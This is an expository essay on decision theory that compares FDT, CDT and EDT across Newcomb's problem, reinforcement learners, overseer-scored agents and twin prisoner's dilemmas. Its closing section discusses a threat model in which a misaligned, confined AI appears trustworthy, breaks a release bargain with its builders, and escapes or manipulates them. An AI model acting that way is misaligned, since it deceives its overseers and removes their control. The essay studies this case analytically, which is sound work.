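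A predictor who uses group statistics is a harder problem for FDT. In Neal's example, the predictor forecasts the more common choice in the player's group and is right 80% of the time, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. FDT, in its simple form, still recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor knows only the player's nationality. A one-boxer could ask an FDT agent why she isn't rich. Her best answer is that one-boxers mostly come from luckier groups, and that within any group two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead. A causal decision theorist answers the same question this way in the original problem.

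Yudkowsky and Soares could call this version unfair, since the money depends on the player's group. But as Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists can also call the standard version unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box that the player can't affect. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. Each theory does best on the problems it counts as fair, and Schwarz finds no independent test on which FDT always wins.

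Sjölander's comparison, in which a policy-maker switches a whole population from one theory to another, doesn't rely on any of these notions of fairness. In it, the one-boxing theory does better when the predictor reads code and the two-boxing theory does better when the predictor uses age and education, so FDT's advice matches the result in both cases. But a causal decision theorist will accept both results as advice to programmers and still deny that they apply to an agent facing the boxes.

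### Choosing what to score

Schwarz thinks it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it earns the most over its lifetime, but the answer needn't be FDT. If someone is waiting to offer FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones, a wise engineer won't build an FDT agent. A reader objected that no theory can protect its followers from being punished for following it, so the example can't count against FDT. The objection seems right about fairness, but engineers have to build for the world they are in, whether or not it is fair. For our world, Schwarz would choose a CDT agent that cares about others, changing its goals instead of its decision theory. This agent would still two-box, but he thinks situations like Newcomb's hardly ever arise.

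Schwarz prefers another test, which compares how well the theories do in many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Someone already facing a blackmailer does better by paying, and someone looking at a full transparent box does better by taking both boxes. By this test, selfish CDT agents generally beat selfish FDT agents. FDT's defenders will answer that their agents seldom face the blackmailer and usually find the box full. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is better.

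In Schwarz's procreation example, which theory does better depends on how we compare them. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable, but she values even a miserable existence above none. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. According to Schwarz, FDT recommends that she have children, because if it recommended otherwise, her father would probably have had none and she wouldn't exist. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to her, a miserable one 1 and non-existence 0. If we hold the father fixed as an FDT agent who had a child, a CDT daughter gets 10 and an FDT daughter gets 1. If father and daughter always follow the same theory, the FDT daughter still gets 1, but the CDT daughter gets 0 because her father stayed childless.

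Redefining the agent can make a theory win. Suppose a "genetic" decision theory treats everyone with the same genes as a single agent making a single choice. It recommends one-boxing against the predictor who goes by DNA. If genes really do fix the choice, its followers will usually find the box full and end up richer than FDT agents who took both boxes. Few people would conclude from this that they are their genes. The theory also relies on the testable claim that people with the same genes choose alike. Identical twins often don't, and a theory that ignored this would give them bad advice. FDT's claim that a program and its exact copy will return the same output is much safer, but it also needs evidence other than how much FDT agents win.

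For Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads the code and is right 99% of the time, the possible scores look like this:

| What the score compares | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, when the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Acts, when the box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Programs submitted before the predictor reads the code | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Programs installed after the predictor has read a one-boxer | $990,000 | $991,000 |

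Causal decision theorists and their opponents can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what to score. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between several measures when they say that FDT gets the most utility. Demski replies that updateless decision theory uses a definite measure, the expected value of a policy according to the agent's own prior probabilities. That answers the charge of vagueness, but a causal decision theorist who wants to know which act is best will ask why we should score policies. Comparing winnings can't answer that question, because we first have to decide whether to compare acts, programs or policies.

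## How much is left for the agent to decide once its designer has set its goals and rewards?

A programmer can write the choice of boxes directly into the code, but designers of learning systems usually define a reward and leave the system to find whatever behaviour earns the most. The designer still has to decide what to reward, because the agent will act on that decision.

### An agent and its overseer

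*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) models an agent that tries only to get the highest score from an overseer, who may be a person or a piece of software. The overseer scores each action by estimating how well things have turned out by the designer's standards. In Newcomb's problem, the overseer estimates how much money the agent has won.

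In this arrangement, the agent uses one decision theory to predict the score each action will bring, and the overseer uses a second to estimate the money, which she may not be able to see. Let U be the money, R the score, *a* the action, *o* whatever else the overseer observes, and E expected value.

- An evidential overseer gives the score R = E(U | a, o).
- A causal overseer gives the score R = E(U | do(a), o).
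- An EDT agent picks the action with the highest E(R | a).
- A CDT agent picks the action with the highest E(R | do(a)).

Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. Her score is then simply that amount, whichever theory she holds, because knowing which boxes the agent took adds nothing to a sum she has already counted. An EDT agent expects these scores:

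- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

It therefore one-boxes. A CDT agent two-boxes for the usual extra $1,000.

In the other version, someone covertly spends the winnings on whatever the designer values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer now scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Even a CDT agent then one-boxes, because its action causes the score. A causal overseer holds fixed the probability that the box is full. If she puts it at 50%, she scores one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Two-boxing also scores $1,000 more at any other probability, so even an EDT agent two-boxes.

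| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Evidential | One-box | One-box |
| EDT | Causal | One-box | Two-box |
| CDT | Evidential | Two-box | One-box |
| CDT | Causal | Two-box | Two-box |

The agent's decision theory determines its behaviour when the overseer sees the money, and the overseer's decision theory determines it when she sees only the action. Oesterheld's proof for the first case relies on the law of total expectation. If you know that someone will have more evidence than you, you can't expect the extra evidence to move their estimate in any particular direction. The agent's forecast of the score therefore equals its own forecast of the money. When the overseer sees only the action, the action and the score are correlated only because the action causes the score. E(R | a) and E(R | do(a)) are then equal, so EDT and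 CDT agents agree on what to do. The agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem and only has to find which of two actions gets the higher score.

Once the agent has acted, a causal overseer agrees with the evidential overseer about how much money it probably made, which is $900,000 if it took one box and $101,000 if it took both. But if she uses those estimates as scores, she trains the agent to one-box, which she thinks is irrational. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of what it made.

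Many overseers will see some of the results and have to infer the rest. Suppose an evidential overseer sees the money half the time and otherwise scores only the action. For a CDT agent, one-boxing loses $1,000 when she sees the money and gains $799,000 when she doesn't, for an average gain of $399,000. With a causal overseer and an EDT agent, one-boxing gains $799,000 when she sees the money and loses $1,000 when she doesn't, so the average is the same. When the overseer sees the money half the time, then, the agent two-boxes only if it and its overseer are both causal.

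### What the result assumes

The overseer must know everything the agent knows. An evidential overseer who wrongly believed that the predictor guesses at random would score one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, which would teach the agent to take both boxes. She must also score each choice by the result she expects from it. If she awarded points for one-boxing on principle, she would settle the choice as completely as a programmer who wrote it into the code.

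The model covers a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a policy. It also leaves out the subjunctive dependence that FDT relies on. Oesterheld suggests adding the shared computation to the causal graph as a common cause, much as Yudkowsky does, and says the results would carry over.

If a designer wants the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, the overseer should score each action before she sees its results. Oesterheld is modelling a 2014 proposal for such agents by Paul Christiano, who considers this essential. Scores assigned without seeing the results are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and the results, Oesterheld advises giving her and the agent the same decision theory.

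### What a learner picks up from its rewards

Oesterheld's agent already has a decision theory and a model of the world. A reinforcement learning system, by contrast, tries actions, tracks the rewards they bring and takes the more rewarding ones more often. Its designer may never have considered whether it should treat its actions as evidence or as interventions.

Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that a learner that repeats whatever has worked well ends up following EDT. With the 90% predictor, its one-boxing rounds average about $900,000 and its two-boxing rounds about $101,000. These averages estimate the conditional expectations in EDT's formula.

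An early simulation had a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) models an underwater robot and a human who each decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. Refusing saves the robot 1,000 whatever the human does, just as taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast. The simulation fixed in advance how often the two choices would match. The robot loses 2,000 if both repair and 3,000 if neither does, so repairing is better on average when the choices match more than 75% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, a standard learning algorithm learned to repair when matches were very likely and to refuse when they were very unlikely, but it chose at random when the probability was near 75%.

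Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), found the opposite for learners that estimate the value of each action separately. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to one-box but can't foresee which action it will pick in a given round. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. If the learner one-boxes with probability *p*, the box is full with probability *p*, which gives these averages:

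| Chance of one-boxing | One-boxing rounds | Two-boxing rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner two-boxes more often. The box is then full less often, and the learner's average reward falls towards 5, although a learner that always one-boxed would get 10. Because the predictor can't foresee each action, the learner is in effect running a randomised trial.

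Bell and colleagues study learners that keep trying every action and increasingly favour the one with the highest recorded value. They prove that if such a learner's value estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available to a learner following that policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that stopped experimenting early could stay with one-boxing, because it would never find out what two-boxing pays.

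Some learners can't settle on any policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the traveller will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't settle on that.

Bell and colleagues expect similar problems with self-driving cars. Suppose a test has a car drive carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may do better in the test. But once people know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, making it slower and less safe than it was in the test.

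The robot simulation is compatible with Bell and colleagues' theorem because the two assume different predictors. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor who foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy poses an ordinary learning problem, in which one-boxing can win. A predictor with the learner's code may or may not be of this type. If it also copies the state of the learner's random-number generator, it can foresee every action, and the learner finds that one-boxing yields a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5. If it knows only the probability of each action, the same learner ends up two-boxing. Training can therefore fix the choice even if neither the designer nor the learner has any view about Newcomb's problem.

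By Drescher's standard, the trained system still makes a choice, because it compares two numbers as the five-line program does. But its numbers come from training. Against the predictor who knows only the probabilities, they end up near 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

### Learning about whole policies

A designer who wants a one-boxer can have the system learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies environments that react to the learner's policy, as when people change how they use a recommendation system. The usual method is to find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, let the environment react, and retrain.

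In Newcomb's problem, this method leads to two-boxing. If the designer starts with a one-boxer, the opaque box is always full, so retraining produces an agent that takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and further retraining changes nothing, because taking both is still better than taking only the empty box. Chen and Huang call such a policy "stable" and point out that it can be worse than the optimal one.

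Chen and Huang's algorithm instead tries slightly different policies, lets the environment react to each, and moves towards the ones with better overall results. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the average reward is 5 + 5*p*, where *p* is the probability of one-boxing. Any small increase in *p* raises this average, so the algorithm would move towards one-boxing. Chen and Huang prove that it reaches the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly to policy changes and the learner gets a bonus for varied behaviour that is large enough relative to that response.

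In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies from the start. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign probabilities to everything they are unsure about. Such an agent considers a set of possible models of the world and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

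In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability *p* of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that policy. It forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the average payoff is

$10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + $1 × (1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing yields $9 and always two-boxing yields $2. One-boxing is the better policy when accuracy is above 0.55, the same threshold Neal gave for prizes in this ratio. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy and got the payoff given by the formula.

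Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say it had nothing to learn, so their result doesn't show that an agent can learn to one-box. Because the problem was fully known, the agent also had only one model to consider, which made looking for the worst case the same as calculating an ordinary average. The agent did the calculation itself, but its design determined that it would one-box, because its designers had it compare policies and told it that the forecast depends on its policy.

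An agent's design can also lead it to EDT without anyone explicitly choosing that theory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Standard learners treat their own policy as separate from the world, but these agents treat themselves as part of it. They can therefore take their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, and Meulemans and colleagues show that they then reason as EDT recommends.

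### Where does one agent end and another begin?

So far, the designer has chosen what the agent values and how it reasons or learns. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) argues that designers must also choose where one agent ends and another begins. Economists and AI researchers usually take this boundary as given. The rules of chess or poker make it clear, but deployed systems have no such rules.

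Conitzer's main example is a self-driving car whose maker updates the software of all its cars together, using data the cars have recorded. Saying that each car has its own AI is awkward when they are all parts of one larger system. But a buyer may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. If it doesn't, she may not buy it, even if it would be safer than her current car.

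The boundary of an agent can also differ from one function to another. Designers could build cars that each protect their own passengers but share all their data, so that they act as separate agents on the road and as one agent when they learn. Designers could also build cars that give everyone's safety equal weight but share little data.

Memory is another way to draw the boundary. Conitzer suggests that if designers erase a machine's memory whenever it starts to serve a new customer, we may think of it as several agents in turn. Erasing memory can also leave an agent unsure about its own situation, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose a car's AI takes over only in emergencies and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who each have one emergency, and half have careless drivers, who each have two. When the AI takes over, a halfer would put the chance that the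 driver is careful at 1/2, and a thirder at 1/3.

Conitzer thinks it may not matter which of these beliefs designers give the AI, as long as they combine the belief with a suitable decision theory. The philosopher R. Briggs proved in 2010 that, in a certain class of problems, thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT both avoid sets of bets that guarantee a loss. But Conitzer found in 2015 that agents who follow EDT can accept such bets in a slightly broader class of problems, so the designers' choice isn't entirely free.

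In Newcomb's problem, the goals a designer gives an agent can change what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends when the agent may be the predictor's simulation. As in Neal's argument, the agent should one-box if the designer has the simulated and real runs work for the same owner, but two-box if each run values only the money it can collect itself.

Conitzer accepts that designers can commit their agents in advance and might as well do so, but thinks FDT goes too far. In one example, a perfect predictor pays you $100 if it expects that you would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, at a cost equivalent to $1,000. According to Conitzer, FDT tells you to cause the disaster even if you first hear of the game after the predictor has decided not to pay. Conitzer finds this unacceptable and hopes for a better theory that also clarifies the blurred boundaries between agents, their designers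 and the people they represent.

A designer has only limited power to decide what counts as a separate agent. The maker of two cars can decide whether they share data and whose safety each one protects, but if the cars run the same deterministic software on the same inputs, they will do the same thing whether the maker counts them as one agent or two.

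## Do copies and similar agents decide together?

Two copies of a program, like those in the two cars, can face a version of Newcomb's problem without a predictor, in which each gets the million only if the other makes a certain choice. Both copies clearly choose, whereas one can doubt whether anything inside a predictor really does. The question is whether the copies make two decisions or one.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

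Two agents with identical code sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each can cooperate, which sends $1,000,000 to the other, or defect, which takes $1,000 for itself. Each cares only about its own money. With the amounts that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent's payoffs are these:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

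This is the table for Newcomb's problem with different labels. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the labels are the only difference. His argument strips away the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem:

1. In both problems, the agent can take $1,000 or leave it. It may also get $1,000,000, and nothing it does now can affect that.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the million arrives if the predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000. The forecast needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't influence it.
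3. Nobody has to make a forecast at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could justify one.
4. The best process of this kind is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does.
5. The other prisoner is already in the same situation, and is at least a rough replica.

Each prisoner is the other's replica, so Lewis treats their dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. A rough replica is enough, because causal and evidential decision theory disagree whenever the agent puts the replica's reliability above 0.5005, the same threshold as for a predictor. Lewis measures reliability as the average of the probability that the choices match if the agent takes the $1,000 and the probability that they match if it doesn't.

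Under EDT, cooperating with an exact copy is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000. FDT gives the same figures because the decision function's single output determines the choice in both rooms. CDT recommends defecting, which adds $1,000 whatever the other agent does, so two CDT agents get $1,000 each. Lewis accepted this result and thought defecting was rational even if the prisoners were certain to choose alike.

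The simulation argument can't change CDT's advice here, because in the dilemma as stated each agent wants money for itself. An agent that doesn't know which copy it is still gains $1,000 for itself by defecting, whichever one it is. If both cared only about the original agent's money, the earlier calculation would apply, and an agent with an even chance of being the copy would expect to gain $499,500 by cooperating instead of defecting.

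Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, finds it crazy to defect against an exact copy, and regards this case as the clearest evidence against CDT. A CDT agent that is 99% sure its copy will defect values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000. But anyone who knew the set-up would expect an agent that cooperates to get $1 million, because its copy would cooperate too.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if the code in fact defects on these inputs, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as a mismatch, so it is unclear why the agent should treat mutual cooperation as available and dismiss the mismatch. But before it finishes deliberating, the agent can rule out a mismatch by proving that the two choices are the same, while perhaps being unable to prove what they will be, much as Slepnev's agents can't prove what they will do. A causal decision theorist can grant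 that and still say that a proof that the choices match doesn't show what an act causes.

### Control, a shared algorithm or a group

People who agree that the copies should cooperate describe the pair in different ways. Carlsmith says that each copy controls the other, so you can make words appear on your copy's whiteboard, light years away, by writing them on your own. Leslie (1991) coined the word "quasi-causing" for this. In Leslie's example, someone with a perfect double in another part of the universe can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie denies that this is true causation but thinks it is just as good for getting things done.

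Soares prefers to say that one algorithm governs both agents, as he argued about the stag hunt in his exchange with Carlsmith. Carlsmith answered that he could still imagine a sense of control, since a good enough predictor of him would probably hunt hare if he did. Soares allowed that you control a predictor who looks at you and copies your answer. He also made an exception for complete duplicates in identical rooms. In his view, there is no further fact about which of them is you, so "you" refers to both, and you act in two places.

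The stag hunt alone can't show which of these descriptions is correct. A CDT agent who expects the other player to hunt the stag will hunt it too, so two players can coordinate without sharing anything except accurate expectations. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a CDT agent defects whatever it expects the other player to do.

One can also treat the pair as a group that chooses jointly. Hurley (2003) argues in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* that judging acts by their consequences does not require the acting unit to be an individual. Units can overlap, which raises the question of which one should act. One of her examples is the game of Hi-Lo. In a typical version, two players get $10 each if both choose "high", $1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. A player reasoning alone has a reason to choose "high" only if she expects the other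 to do so, but if she asks what the two of them should do, the answer is that both should choose "high".

Woodard defends the related idea that a person can have a reason to do something because it is part of a good pattern of action, such as mutual cooperation, even if it doesn't cause the rest of the pattern. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a person who cooperates for this reason gets nothing if the other player reasons individually and defects, so acting on the idea is safest when both players are known to think this way.

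These descriptions agree about exact copies that receive the same inputs, but some experiments would distinguish between them. If an engineer edits one of the two machines so that it defects, the other still cooperates, so neither machine causally controls the other. If the engineer instead edits the source code before anyone copies it, both machines change. The shared-algorithm description fits both results most naturally. Carlsmith can also accept both results, because he never claimed that a signal passes between the rooms.

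To separate a shared algorithm from a group, one can raise the payoff for a lone defector to $5,000,000 and leave the others as they were. A group now does best if exactly one member defects. Two deterministic copies with identical inputs can't arrange that, because whatever one does, the other does. On average, each agent would get:

- $1,000,000 if both always cooperate
- about $1,563,000 if each cooperates with probability 0.625, using its own source of random numbers
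- $2,500,000 if a coin toss that both can see assigns the two roles

The copies need something that tells them apart to reach the last figure, such as the numbers used in the discussion of policies. One shared policy can then assign each copy a role, and the pair behaves exactly as a group would. Copies without numbers can't divide the work, even though they share an algorithm.

Players with quite different code can still act as a group, as people do in Hi-Lo. They can also cooperate by making two clearly separate decisions if each cares about the other, as Schwarz's preferred agents do in *On Functional Decision Theory*. With the original payoffs, a CDT agent cooperates if it values a dollar for its twin more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

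### How similar is similar enough?

Exact copies are rare outside computers. Carlsmith considers a pair in which one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or in which the copying introduced small errors. He thinks the correlation between their choices would very probably survive and that the agent should take it into account. A light signaling that the other copy has already chosen is more likely to break the correlation, because the copy that chose first never saw the light and some agents treat this news as a reason to defect.

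Whether a difference between two copies affects what they do depends on how their code uses it. The five-line program ignores its observation, so neither a hat nor a light could make two machines running it act differently. But a program that defects whenever the light is on will not act the same as an identical copy that sees no light.

The evidence that two people are similar is mostly statistical. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for $1,000,000 to go to the other. On the day of the payments, each discovers that she can cancel the one she arranged and take $1,000 instead. Alice knows little about how Sue thinks, but considers them both typical embezzlers.

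Let *p* be the chance Alice gives to Sue's cooperating while she is evenly split about her own choice. Suppose that her own cooperation would raise this chance to *p* + δ and her own defection would lower it to *p* − δ. EDT then compares:

- Cooperating: (*p* + δ) × $1,000,000
- Defecting: (*p* − δ) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is better by 2δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when δ is above 0.0005. The value of *p* makes no difference.

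Neal also works out how much Alice would have to know for δ to fall below that level. Suppose her knowledge is equivalent to having seen 2*a* embezzlers in this position, of whom *a* cooperated and *a* defected. She therefore starts at *p* = 1/2. If she treats her own choice as one more case, cooperating moves her estimate for Sue to (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1), which means that

δ = 1/(4*a* + 2)

After 10 cases, δ is about 0.045, and cooperating is better under EDT by about $89,900. That advantage shrinks to one dollar after 998 cases, and after 1,000 cases cooperating is worse by one dollar. An EDT agent should therefore cooperate with a stranger unless it has already seen about a thousand people like the two of them make this choice, and few people have that much evidence about anybody.

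The chance that Sue's choice matches Alice's can be different when Alice cooperates and when she defects. If it is 20% when she cooperates and 90% when she defects, the average is 55%, well above Lewis's threshold. EDT values cooperating at $200,000 and defecting at $101,000, so it recommends cooperating, although Alice would then have an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would take only one box against a predictor with this record, and suspects they would find it easier to cooperate with Sue.

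One might object that Alice can feel which way she is leaning, and that this inclination already gives her all the evidence about Sue that her choice could. Neal quotes a reply from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. Ahmed argues that if the two women share a way of deliberating, and not merely a temptation, Alice can learn where the deliberation leads only by finishing it. Her choice would then give her evidence about Sue that she lacks until she makes it. Neal accepts that EDT and CDT do conflict here.

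FDT recommends cooperating only if enough of the correlation between the two women's choices comes from a shared way of reasoning. Suppose that education makes both women more likely to cooperate but doesn't make them reason in the same way. Their choices are then correlated, but education works like the lesion in the smoking problem, so FDT recommends defecting. A small effect from shared reasoning is enough, since cooperating is worth the $1,000 if the function's output changes the chance that Sue cooperates by more than 0.001. For two strangers, nobody knows how to measure the part of the correlation that comes from shared reasoning.

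### Why Neal would still defect

Although EDT's threshold is easy to reach, Neal thinks Alice should defect. He doubts Lewis's equivalence because a predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts what a particular participant will do, whereas Sue's choice is no more informative about Alice than about Mary or any other embezzler. He therefore compares the dilemma to what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the box holds the million if more than half of some population would take one box.

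Neal then asks who ends up richer if employers hire embezzlers in random pairs. Let *q* be the share who cooperate. Cooperators average *q* × $1,000,000, and defectors average $1,000 more, because both kinds are paired with cooperators equally often. Defectors who are asked why they aren't rich can therefore reply that they are slightly richer than the cooperators.

Cooperators can do better on average only if there are separate groups that cooperate at different rates. Suppose that 80% cooperate in one group and 20% in another of the same size, and that people meet only members of their own group. Cooperators then average $680,000 and defectors $321,000. But within each group defectors still average $1,000 more, and a person's choice about the payment doesn't change which group she is in. Neal attributes the remaining discomfort to morality. By stipulation, Alice cares nothing for Sue, and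 people find it hard to judge what is rational for someone like that.

His voting example is a harder case for EDT. A selfish voter supports the liberal candidate. She is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She believes that her decision whether to vote is good evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but no evidence of what anyone else will do. Most conscientious people support the other candidate. Under EDT, her own vote is therefore bad news, and she should stay at home even if voting takes almost no effort. If she and the other conscientious voters were one decision-maker, most of its members would want the other candidate to win.

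An FDT agent can agree with Neal about much of this, since a shared personality trait needn't be a shared computation. They disagree about exact software copies. Neal relies on random pairing, but a program paired with its own copy always meets a cooperator if it cooperates. This resembles an extreme version of his separate groups, with only one kind of code in each group. Neal would say that a program can't choose its group. A defender of FDT would answer that the program is choosing what its code returns.

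### Is an ancestor part of the decision-maker?

If running the same function makes two agents one decision-maker, they needn't be alive at the same time. Schwarz uses this against FDT in his procreation case. He argues that FDT would tell a daughter to have children, even though they would make her miserable, because her father faced the same choice and followed the same theory.

Following the same theory isn't enough to connect the father's decision to his daughter's, because the decision function's output depends on what the agent believes, wants and observes. If the father liked children, the function had a different input in his case, so his choice doesn't show what it returns for hers. Schwarz reads FDT more broadly and takes it to be about what would happen if the theory in general recommended an act. He also stipulates that the father faced exactly the same choice, and under that stipulation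 FDT does include the father's choice in her decision.

How strong the connection must be depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. The earlier discussion used 10 for a happy life, 1 for a miserable one and 0 for never existing. Let *d* be the amount by which her chance of existing falls if the function returns "stay childless". Having children is worth 1 to her, and staying childless is worth 10 × (1 − *d*), so FDT recommends children only if *d* is above 0.9. If she valued existing so much that even a miserable life was worth 8, FDT would recommend children for any *d* above 0.2.

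For the father's choice to be the same as hers, he must also have believed that his own father followed FDT, and so on back through the family. But someone must have been the first to follow it. If that person knew they were first, their input was different and FDT would have recommended staying childless, so the line would never have begun. The case therefore requires either a founder who was mistaken about being first or a family in which nobody can be sure of not being the founder, which makes it stranger but not impossible.

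FDT also has to ignore the daughter's knowledge that she exists. If she held that fixed, she would stay childless, just as an agent that holds the full transparent box fixed takes both boxes. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov treats such cases as a reason to identify the agent with the algorithm. He imagines five numbered rooms in which copies write a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number differs from the written one by at most 1. If the code outputs 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If it outputs 7, all the rooms are empty. It is less odd to say that the algorithm determines where it runs than to say that somebody in a room controls whether anyone was ever there.

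On that view, the same algorithm runs in both father and daughter, but they don't share an aim. The father had a child for the sake of his own existence, not his daughter's, and she would have one for the sake of hers. Each accepts a miserable life to ensure their own birth, which has already happened. Schwarz thinks a theory that recommends this must be wrong. Someone who accepts FDT's recommendation when they can see the million has little reason to reject it here, except that the father is so unlikely to have reasoned as his daughter does.

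### Are people and an AI they build partners in one decision?

Some people have hoped that an AI with the wrong goals would still share resources with humanity, because agents that follow FDT or UDT cooperate with each other. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares argues that these people misunderstand the theories. An agent that follows FDT or UDT leaves the $1,000 behind only if the predictor's action depends on what the agent will do, and it defects against a rock painted with the word "cooperate".

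His main example is an AI that wants only paperclips and is still locked up. Its builders offer to release it if it promises to give them half the universe later. Let *h* be the chance that they release it if it would keep this promise, and *l* the chance that they release it if it would not. Keeping the promise gives the AI half the universe with probability *h*, and breaking it gives the whole universe with probability *l*, so the AI does better by keeping it only if *h* is more than twice *l*.

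Now suppose the builders study the code, can't understand parts of it, and guess that there is a 50% chance the AI will give them half the universe as agreed. They reason that an expected quarter of the universe is better than nothing and release it. They would have done the same with an AI that looked identical to them and planned to cheat, so *h* and *l* are equal and the AI keeps everything, even though both sides accept the same decision theory. The builders' choice has to depend on what this particular AI will do, possibly far in the future and after it has changed a great deal. In program games, each program can make its choice depend on what the other will do by reading the other's code. People can't yet read an AI in that way, and Soares adds that the AI has every reason to look trustworthy whether or not it is. He also expects it to escape or manipulate its builders long before any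 bargain.

Noosphere89 (2022) disagrees in *Logical Decision Theories*, expecting AI to improve slowly enough for people to keep understanding it. Noosphere89 thinks that methods for drawing out what an AI knows will probably supply the missing connection, so that it can't trick people into a bad deal. Soares had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that anyone who could verify that an AI will keep such a bargain could use the same skill to build one that helps people without a bargain. Verification would then make the bargain unnecessary, though it might still be possible. However, finding out what an AI knows today is easier than predicting what its successor will do with half a universe, and Noosphere89 doesn't explain how to get from one to the other.

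The less the builders ask for, the weaker the connection between their choice and the AI's needs to be for the AI to do better by agreeing. If they ask for a share *s* instead of half, the AI does better by handing it over whenever a plan to cheat would lower its chance of release by more than the fraction *s*. A commenter on Soares's essay accepts his argument about large shares but thinks that AIs with the wrong goals are still somewhat likely to use between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want. The end of the essay considers a much smaller request, for a single star system. To refuse it, the AI must be about as sure that the builders' choice didn't depend on its own as one can be that a fair coin won't land heads 75 times in a row. Soares thinks the AI could be that sure, because it could study the builders and see that they never looked at the part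 of its code that mattered. The commenter replies that this part of the essay almost admits that a tiny share is plausible.
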